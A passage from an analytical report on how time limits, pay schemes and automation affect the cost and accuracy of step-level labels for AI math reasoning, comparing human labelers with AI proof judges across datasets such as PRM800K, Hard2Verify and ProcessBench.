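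| University-level proof, QEDBENCH | roughly 22 to 44 minutes | estimated from total hours |
| Medical exam answer, FindTheFlaws | 29 minutes | median reported by clinicians |
| Olympiad solution, Hard2Verify | 90 minutes | average for marking, before review |

The estimate for QEDBENCH comes from dividing the experts' total grading time, more than 1,000 hours, by the 1,360 proofs that five models wrote for 272 problems. The average is more than 44 minutes per proof if one expert graded each, or more than 22 minutes per grader if two did.

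A five-minute limit would be generous for many grade-school solutions, but it is only an eighteenth of the average time for marking an olympiad solution. The PRM800K example falls in between. Its labeler found the error in the third step and could stop there. A labeler checking a correct solution has to read to the end, so a uniform limit is tightest for solutions that have no errors or whose first error comes late.

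Careful checking can fail even with plenty of time. The clinicians in FindTheFlaws were often wrong even though they spent about half an hour on each question, and the Loughborough students missed flaws that mathematicians caught after reading for about as long. A longer time limit probably helps most when the labeler already knows what to check.

Selden and Selden's students judged many more arguments correctly after rereading and discussing them, but the interviewer's questions may have drawn their attention to faults they wouldn't have found on their own, no matter how much time they had.

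### Why slow labels can look worse

Comparing quick labels with slow ones can be a misleading way to measure how time affects accuracy, because hard solutions take longer to label and also cause more mistakes.

In the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, contractors needed more time to reach a correct verdict when the model's writing was harder to follow, and they were also wrong more often. The difficult writing caused the errors, not the extra time.

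An invented example shows how the effect can reverse the result. It has 200 labels, half quick and half slow:

| | Quick labels | Slow labels |
|---|---|---|
| Easy solutions | 72 of 80 correct (90%) | 19 of 20 correct (95%) |
| Hard solutions | 10 of 20 correct (50%) | 52 of 80 correct (65%) |
| All solutions | 82 of 100 correct (82%) | 71 of 100 correct (71%) |

Slow labels are more accurate on both easy and hard solutions, yet they are 11 points less accurate overall because most of them are for hard solutions. If both groups had the same number of easy and hard solutions, quick labels would be 70% accurate and slow labels 80%. A manager who looked only at the bottom row might shorten the time limit and make the labels worse.

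The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Labelers who click through solutions without reading them are fast and inaccurate, so including them makes extra time seem to improve accuracy more than it does. The recorded times may also be wrong, since someone who leaves a task open during lunch will appear to be a very slow labeler.

The public release of PRM800K could support a better comparison, because it records how long each labeler took and many of them answered the same quality-check questions. Comparing different people on the same question removes differences in difficulty, and comparing a person's speed with their own usual speed removes some of the differences in skill. The data still can't show whether a labeler who took unusually long over a question was checking it carefully or was confused.

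### Piece rates, fatigue and long solutions

Paying per solution also makes people hurry. If a vendor pays $15 for each solution, a labeler who takes ten minutes earns $90 an hour, while one who takes twenty minutes to be more careful earns $45. Removing a timer wouldn't change this, but paying by the hour would. Some vendors combine time limits with pay that discourages extra work. The Telus worker in the table could keep reviewing a video after five minutes, but said the extra time was unpaid.

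Fatigue can lower accuracy even without a time limit, because a labeler may miss an error in the fifth hour that they would have caught in the first. Kirchner and colleagues limited each contractor to a total of four hours in their main experiment. At 45 seconds each, all 15,983 judgments would have taken at most about 200 hours, or less than three hours per person. Fatigue is therefore less of a concern there than in the month-long pilot.

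A fixed time limit puts more pressure on labelers when solutions are longer. Ten minutes allows one minute per step for a ten-step solution, but only 12 seconds per step for a 50-step one. The former Outlier worker complained of this kind of mismatch, a five-minute average for a task that included reading an essay. At 240 words a minute, reading 1,200 words once takes the full five minutes, leaving no time to check anything or write feedback. A limit that depends on length would be fairer, though some short proofs take much longer to check than long calculations.

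### An experiment that would isolate time

To measure how a time limit affects accuracy, researchers would have to assign limits at random. Each labeler would judge some solutions under every limit, and each solution would be judged under every limit, but no labeler would see the same solution twice. Differences in difficulty or skill would then tend to cancel out. The researchers should compare results by the limit they assigned rather than by the minutes people used, because using minutes would again confuse the effect of time with the effect of difficulty.

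Labelers should earn the same hourly rate for the whole session, even if they finish early, so that nobody gains by rushing. Short sessions in random order would reduce the effect of fatigue. About half of the solutions should contain an error at a known step, with some errors early and others late. The researchers should report false acceptances and false rejections separately. One group should have no time limit, to show how long people choose to take.

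The researchers would need about 290 verdicts under each time limit to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% between two limits. That would take at most 66 hours of labeling for grade-school problems with limits of 45 seconds, three minutes and ten minutes, and up to 725 hours for olympiad solutions with limits of 15, 45 and 90 minutes. Both figures are somewhat low because they leave out the group without a limit and treat every verdict as independent.

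The olympiad version would be more useful if both mathematicians and non-experts took part. If extra time improved only the mathematicians' labels, vendors would have little reason to give non-experts more time on such problems. But if it improved the non-experts' labels as much, some of the errors that seem to come from a lack of expertise would be due to a lack of time.

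## What does a usable step label cost, and when is expert labor worth buying?

A step label on an olympiad proof costs roughly $14 to $27 in wages, and one on a high-school competition problem probably costs between $0.10 and $2. In 2026 an AI model can grade an entire proof for less than a cent. Expert labor is therefore worth buying mainly to settle cases where models disagree and to measure how often they are wrong when they agree.

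### From an hourly wage to a usable label

cost per usable label = hourly pay × (1 + vendor markup) × labor hours per label / (1 − share discarded)

The labor hours include review and repeat labeling. Suppose a vendor pays $60 an hour and adds 50%, each label takes five minutes, and the customer discards 20% of the labels. Each usable label then costs 60 × 1.5 × (5/60) / 0.8, or $9.38.

Discarding 20% of the labels raises the cost of each remaining label by 25%, and discarding half doubles it. Uesato and colleagues removed about 20% of their data. ProcessBench discarded about 30% of its solutions after at least three people had labeled each one, so each usable verdict took at least 3 / 0.7, or about 4.3, times as much labor as a single unchecked label.

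*Calpric* (2020), a project on labeling privacy policies, likewise reports one cost per raw label and another per accepted label. Its crowd workers needed 21 minutes per policy when they saw 20 short segments and 90 minutes when they worked through the full document. Step labelers can't save much time by seeing only short segments, because whether a step is correct depends on the steps before it.

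A single judgment can also produce several labels. DeepMind's labelers marked only the first major mistake in each solution, and the researchers derived an average of 6.3 step labels from each judgment. Cost per solution is therefore often better than cost per label for comparing projects.

The formula leaves out the time researchers spend writing instructions and gold labels. It also leaves out unpaid training and waiting, whose cost falls on the labeler, not the customer.

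### Hard2Verify: 16 minutes per label

The Hard2Verify labels of Pandit and colleagues took about 510 hours of marking and review, or 16 minutes each. The labelers' pay is unknown, so the table assumes two rates:

| Assumed hourly pay | Per step label | Per solution | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $13.71 | $127.50 | $25,500 |
| $100 | $27.42 | $255 | $51,000 |

A vendor markup of 43 to 67%, the range estimated for Mercor, would raise the cost of a label from $27 to between $39 and $46. The discard term is probably close to zero, because the researchers dropped unsuitable solutions before labeling began. They started with 240 solutions, from three models that each answered 80 problems.

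Review accounts for 41% of the time. Without knowing how often reviewers changed a label, one can't say whether that money was well spent.

Many of the steps labeled "incorrect" only carry an earlier error forward, so the cost per first error is also useful. The accuracy rates in the paper imply that 158 of the 200 solutions contained at least one error. At $100 an hour, finding each first error cost about $323.

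That is a lot to pay for one training example, but a benchmark is used many times. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 models, so the $51,000 comes to about $1,760 per model, and every later test lowers that average.

### PRM800K: ten cents or two dollars

Lightman and colleagues left about 26% of their 1.09 million labels out of training. The cost of a usable label should include the money spent on the unused ones, some of which were quality checks.

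The time per label is harder to pin down. The paper gives no average. In the greatest-common-factor example, the labeler gave seven ratings in 278 seconds, five of them to alternative versions of the same step. That is about 40 seconds per rating. The table uses this figure along with a faster and a slower assumption:

| Assumed time per label | Total labor | Per usable label at $20 an hour | Per usable label at $50 an hour |
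|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 4,500 hours | $0.11 | $0.28 |
| 40 seconds | 12,100 hours | $0.30 | $0.75 |
| 90 seconds | 27,100 hours | $0.68 | $1.70 |

Total wages are between $90,000 and $1.36 million, before markup. The slowest assumption implies 16 minutes per solution, which seems long for this material, so the true cost was probably in the lower part of the range. An average of the times in the public release could replace these guesses.

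At $50 an hour, a Hard2Verify label costs about 18 times as much as a PRM800K label that takes 40 seconds. Nearly all of the difference comes from labor time.

### Choosing what people label

Stopping at the first error saves labor on flawed solutions. If the first error is equally likely to be in any of ten steps, a labeler reads 5.5 steps on average instead of ten. The cost per label hardly changes, because the labeler also produces fewer labels. But the customer avoids paying for verdicts on steps that build on a mistake, which are the hardest to define and probably the least useful.

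Choosing the right solutions can save more. A reward model learns little from an error it already detects, so OpenAI gave its labelers wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated highly. Lightman and colleagues estimated the benefit in a simulation, with their large PRM standing in for the human labelers:

1. A small reward model scored 1,000 solutions to each problem.
2. The researchers picked the most convincing ones, 80% of them with a wrong final answer.
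3. The large PRM labeled the chosen solutions, and a new reward model learned from those labels.

Labeling selected solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labeling random ones. If human labels gave the same benefit, a 75-cent label on a selected solution would be as useful as $1.95 spent labeling random ones.

Selecting which solutions to label may help less with human labelers than the simulation suggests. An error that a reward model misses may also take a person longer to find, and if selected solutions took twice as long to label, the advantage would fall from a factor of 2.6 to 1.3. The model trained on the largest set also performed slightly below the trend. Retraining the model that selects solutions along the way, as OpenAI had done when collecting the real data, was unstable in the simulation and brought no improvement.

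Selected solutions also can't be used to estimate how often a model makes mistakes, because the researchers picked them for being wrong. An audit of the model's error rate needs a random sample of its solutions.

### Labeling a step by finishing the solution

The most common automatic method judges a step by the answers it leads to, without examining the step itself. A model finishes the solution from that step several times, and software checks how often the final answer is right. If every attempt fails, the step is probably wrong. Researchers built Math-Shepherd, a widely used dataset from 2023, this way.

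*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) introduced OmegaPRM, a faster version that finds the first error by repeated halving. It starts with several attempts to finish the solution from its midpoint. If any succeed, the error must come later, and if none do, it must come earlier. With eight attempts per test, a 16-step solution needs about 32 attempts instead of 128.

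Both correct and false steps can be mislabeled. In the jacket problem from the first section, most attempts that continue from "the two cuts add up to 30%" will end at $102.86, but one may correct the mistake and reach $100. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) counted a step as correct if any of eight attempts succeeded. If a model recovers from a false step 10% of the time, this rule will label the step correct 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸).

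On a hard problem, the model may succeed only 10% of the time even from a correct step. There is then a 43% chance that all eight attempts will fail and the correct step will be marked wrong. A stricter threshold would catch more incorrect steps but also reject more correct ones. When Zhang and colleagues tried stricter thresholds, their reward models got worse.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes these labels as depending heavily on which model writes the continuations, and tries to correct for models that fix their own mistakes. The method also needs a final answer to check, so it can't label an ordinary proof.

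### Human, sampled and model-judged labels compared

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained the same kind of reward model on four sets of labels. Two sets came from sampled continuations, one from a language model that judged each step directly, and one from PRM800K's human labelers.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Finding the first error (ProcessBench) | Choosing the best of 8 answers |
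|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Sampled continuations (Qwen) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Sampled continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |

The ProcessBench score combines the share of flawed solutions in which the model found the first error with the share of correct solutions it accepted. Human labels gave the best score with the least data. When the reward models chose among eight answers, human labels did slightly worse than two of the alternatives, but the differences were tiny. Taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2%, better than any of the four reward models.

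The rankings differ because a model choosing among answers is scored only on whether the final answer is right. A model trained on sampled continuations learns to predict whether the final answer will be right, which helps it choose among answers but not find errors. In ProcessBench solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, the reward model trained on human labels found the error 38.2% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the one trained on Math-Shepherd.

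Human labels helped most on hard problems. On grade-school problems, the model trained on Qwen's sampled labels scored 74.0, compared with 68.2 for the model trained on human labels. On olympiad problems from OlympiadBench, the human-label model scored 50.7 and the sampled-label model 19.4, partly because the latter accepted only 41.3% of the correct solutions. This would be expected if sampling marks many correct steps wrong because every attempt to finish the problem fails.

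The comparison isn't entirely fair because PRM800K also differs in its problems and solutions. Only the labels from the model judge and from Qwen's sampled continuations cover the same ones.

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods and kept a solution only if both placed the first error in the same step. A reward model trained on the roughly 40% of the data that remained did about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Their final models, trained on data filtered this way and without any human step labels, scored 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench, far above the 56.5 scored by a model trained on PRM800K.

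This is the strongest evidence against buying human labels for training in mathematics of this kind, but it doesn't carry over to harder material. The model that scored 78.3 on ProcessBench scored 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify, and discovering this took over 500 hours of new human labeling.

The benefit of clean labels also depends on the kind of reward model. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) deliberately flipped some of PRM800K's labels. Reward models that score each step directly were highly sensitive to the errors, while those that write a critique first were more robust in mathematics. The paper also notes that human labeling of long solutions costs more in law and medicine, so developers there often use automatic labels.

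### Grading a proof for a fraction of a cent

AI judges have become far cheaper than people. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* tested them on 200 AI-written olympiad proofs that experts had already graded. The costs are from May 2026:

| Judge | Agreement with experts on pass or fail | Cohen's kappa | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.716 | $0.0016 |
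| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.664 | $0.0035 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.680 | $0.162 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default setting | 84.0% | 0.655 | $0.035 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | 0 | $0 |

The top four judges are too close to rank. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 85.1% over four runs. The cheapest judge was no worse than one that cost a hundred times as much. Labeling one Hard2Verify solution costs $255 at $100 an hour, which would pay for about 1,600 verdicts from Claude Opus 4.7 or 159,000 from GPT-OSS-120B.

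Those verdicts, though, were single scores for whole proofs, and the judges had a correct solution to compare each proof with. A buyer who needs to know where the error is, or whose problem has no known solution, can't expect the same accuracy.

Requiring several judges to agree makes a pass more trustworthy. On the full set of 1,000 proofs, experts had passed 74.4% of the proofs that a majority of three cheap judges passed, and 85.5% of those that all three passed. Requiring all three to agree still let through about one flawed proof for every six sound ones, and it rejected more sound proofs than majority voting did.

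Small models do worse without a reference solution. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) found balanced accuracies from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models were also up to 25% less likely to give the same verdict three times in a row. They fell behind mostly by accepting flawed proofs. Often they repeated the flawed argument and approved it, or filled in a missing argument themselves and didn't count the gap as an error.

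One of the researchers' remedies uses the second habit by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. Combining 12 calls that used eight different prompts, and passing a proof only if at least eight calls approved it, raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2% on one dataset. No single prompt was enough. The strictest correctly identified only 108 of 140 errors, and one that demanded step-by-step checking made models reject many correct proofs.

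A judge can also misgrade a particular proof even if its average scores are reliable. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProofAutoGrader, which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reference solution and marking guidelines. Its average scores for 14 AI models correlated with experts' scores at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. Across 170 internal Google systems, the correlation was 0.87. Each average covers 30 problems, which lets many individual mistakes cancel out.

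That makes ProofAutoGrader useful for ranking models but less useful for labeling. It sometimes missed high-level logical errors or marked down correct but unusual proofs. Luong and colleagues recommend using it alongside human checking. In a harder test without reference solutions or guidelines, the best model assigned only 54.0% of proofs to the correct grade category out of four.

*GTBench* reports a similar problem with the reasons behind verdicts. Its AI judge and its experts agreed almost exactly on how many graduate-level graph theory proofs GPT-5 got right, at 82% and 81%. But on one topic, the experts found that the most common error in the models' answers was made-up claims, while the judge found that it was using the wrong algorithm. Anyone who needs step labels needs errors identified correctly as well as an accurate count of correct proofs.

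### Which human labels can developers do without?

For math problems with a short final answer, developers can avoid most step labels by rewarding only the answer. Pandit and colleagues point out that recent open-source progress came largely from this kind of training, and they cite work in which process rewards brought only limited improvement over outcome rewards.

There is also a theoretical argument for training on final answers alone. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) showed in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* that a model trained this way learns, in the ideal case, the probability that an unfinished solution will end correctly. They argue that this is more useful for choosing the next step than knowing whether the steps so far are correct. Their 7-billion-parameter model solved 84.7% of grade-school math problems without step labels. *StepWiser* (2025)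 calls intensive human labeling of every step "generally infeasible" for larger and harder datasets, and also trains its judge on labels based on final answers.

Proofs have no final answer to check, but if a model writes them in Lean, a programming language in which software verifies every step, nobody needs to label the steps. A person may still have to confirm that the Lean version states the original problem, but that is much less work than checking the proof. Naik and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that automatic translation into such languages still struggled with the breadth and ambiguity of ordinary written proofs. Models are improving quickly in this area, so mathematics may soon need far fewer step labels.

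Stronger models are also better at judging steps. In Hard2Verify, GPT-5 accepted 94.4% of correct steps and caught 78.7% of incorrect ones, while the older GPT-4.1 accepted 98.2% and caught 14.1%. Giving a model more time to reason helped much more than taking a majority vote of quick verdicts. Models released since then probably do better.

The case for human labels is stronger when developers want explanations that people can follow, because a Lean proof doesn't show whether the accompanying text is sound. It is also stronger in much of science, which has no equivalent of Lean. Software can check the algebra in a chemistry argument, for example, but it can't confirm that the proposed mechanism is the real one.

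Finally, experts are needed to check how accurately AI judges grade. The models tested in QEDBENCH were too lenient, which only became clear when experts graded the same proofs. In a typical example from Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. The human labelers caught the error, but the AI judge Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models, so a developer shouldn't rely on a model to check itself.

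Researchers can get some gold labels cheaply by planting errors in solutions, because they then know where each error is. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) did this with subtle errors in solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Training on synthetic errors improved a judge's agreement with experts. But planted errors may differ from the ones models make naturally, which is why Pandit and colleagues avoided them.

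*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used errors that mathematicians had later corrected in their own papers. These errors are natural, and experts had already found them for free. However, an error's location can be unclear. If an author notes a mistake in Theorem 1, a judge that flags a proposition inside its proof may have found the same mistake or a different one.

### Correcting a model's labels instead of starting from nothing

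A developer can also have a model draft the labels and people correct them. Nobody seems to have measured the savings for reasoning steps, but they are large in other kinds of labeling. *LLMs Accelerate Annotation for Medical Information Extraction* (2023) found that this method cut people's time by 57.6%, with about a 1% loss in quality. Correcting a model's draft took 11.3 minutes per document, while in the baseline one person spent 17.6 minutes labeling the document from scratch and another spent 9.1 minutes refining the result. Compared with the first person's time alone, the saving is only 36%.

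*Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023) found that analyzing the grammar of sentences from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long as correcting a program's output, with no clear difference in accuracy. Labelers also agreed more when they corrected the same output. In step labeling, that agreement could be misleading, because two labelers may have accepted the same wrong suggestion.

The danger is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggestion. One clinician in FindTheFlaws agreed with GPT-4 much more often before hearing how unreliable it was on those questions. Suppose a model's draft marks 20% of the wrong steps as correct, and a labeler working alone would miss 10% of wrong steps. If the labeler checks the draft as carefully as they would check a blank page, only 2% of the errors get through (0.2 × 0.1). If they accept half of the model's "correct" labels without checking,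 11% get through:

0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.11

The draft has then made the labels slightly worse than no help at all.

Reported time savings from suggested labels can leave out the cases where someone accepts a wrong suggestion. *Beyond Active Learning* (2023) timed people as they corrected suggested image labels, half of which were wrong, but its cost estimates counted only the images that ended up with the right label.

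Labelers can give their own verdict before they see the model's, but this saves much less time. As a compromise, labelers can see a list of possible problems without a verdict, as the Open Proof Corpus did, although they may then miss errors that aren't on the list. A vendor could measure anchoring by inserting a few drafts with known errors and counting how many the labelers correct.

### Dividing 10,000 proofs between models and experts

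Errors tend to collect where automatic labelers disagree. *TamilEOT* (2026) labeled when speakers in Tamil phone calls had finished their turn. Its labels were 99.3% accurate when two automatic sources agreed and 93.5% accurate when they didn't, so the disputed 38% of clips contained about 85% of the errors. These figures rest on one person listening to 197 clips, and judging speech is very different from checking proofs, but disagreement between automatic labelers can also guide spending on step labels.

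Suppose a developer needs pass-or-fail verdicts on 10,000 proofs. If an expert takes 40 minutes per proof and costs $150 an hour, including the vendor's share, expert grading would cost $100 per proof, or $1 million in total. Three cheap AI judges could screen all the proofs for about $87 at the May 2026 prices above.

An expert check is worth buying if it corrects enough mistakes. The cost of each additional correct verdict is

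cost of one expert check / (judges' error rate − experts' error rate)

The group sizes in the table roughly follow the study of textbook proofs in which an AI checker voted eight times. The error rates are assumptions. Where the judges disagree, the error rate is for a majority vote.

| Verdict of the three judges | Proofs | Judges wrong | Experts wrong | Cost per additional correct verdict | Proofs sent to experts |
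|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They disagree | 2,600 | 30% | 8% | $455 | all |
| All pass | 4,200 | 7% | 4% | $3,333 | 300 at random |
| All fail | 3,200 | 3% | 4% | no gain | 200 at random |

Experts would grade 3,100 proofs for $310,000, which is $690,000 less than the developer would pay them to grade every proof. About 5.9% of the final verdicts would be wrong, compared with 5.0% if experts graded everything.

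The random samples correct only a few mistakes, but they test the assumed error rates. If experts rejected 21 of the 300 proofs that all the judges had passed, the true rejection rate would probably be between 4% and 10%. If they rejected 60, the estimated error rate would be about 20%, far higher than expected. At that rate, each additional correct verdict would cost $625 instead of $3,333, and the developer should send experts many more of the passed proofs. If the budget allows, two experts should grade each sampled proof independently, since a single expert's mistakes would distort the estimate.

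Step labels would cost more, because the judges also have to agree on where the first error is. If they named different steps in 40% of the proofs they all marked wrong, another 1,280 proofs would go to experts, for a total of about $438,000.

The right budget also depends on what the labels are for. A developer that only needs sound proofs to train on could discard every disputed proof, pay experts only for the random sample of passes, and accept that about 7% of the remaining proofs are flawed. A wrong label in a benchmark affects every model tested, so paying $3,333 to correct one may be reasonable.

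A developer can't fill in any of the table for a field where nobody has compared AI judges with experts, which is the case in most of science. In such a field, the developer should first buy a few hundred expert labels on randomly chosen solutions.
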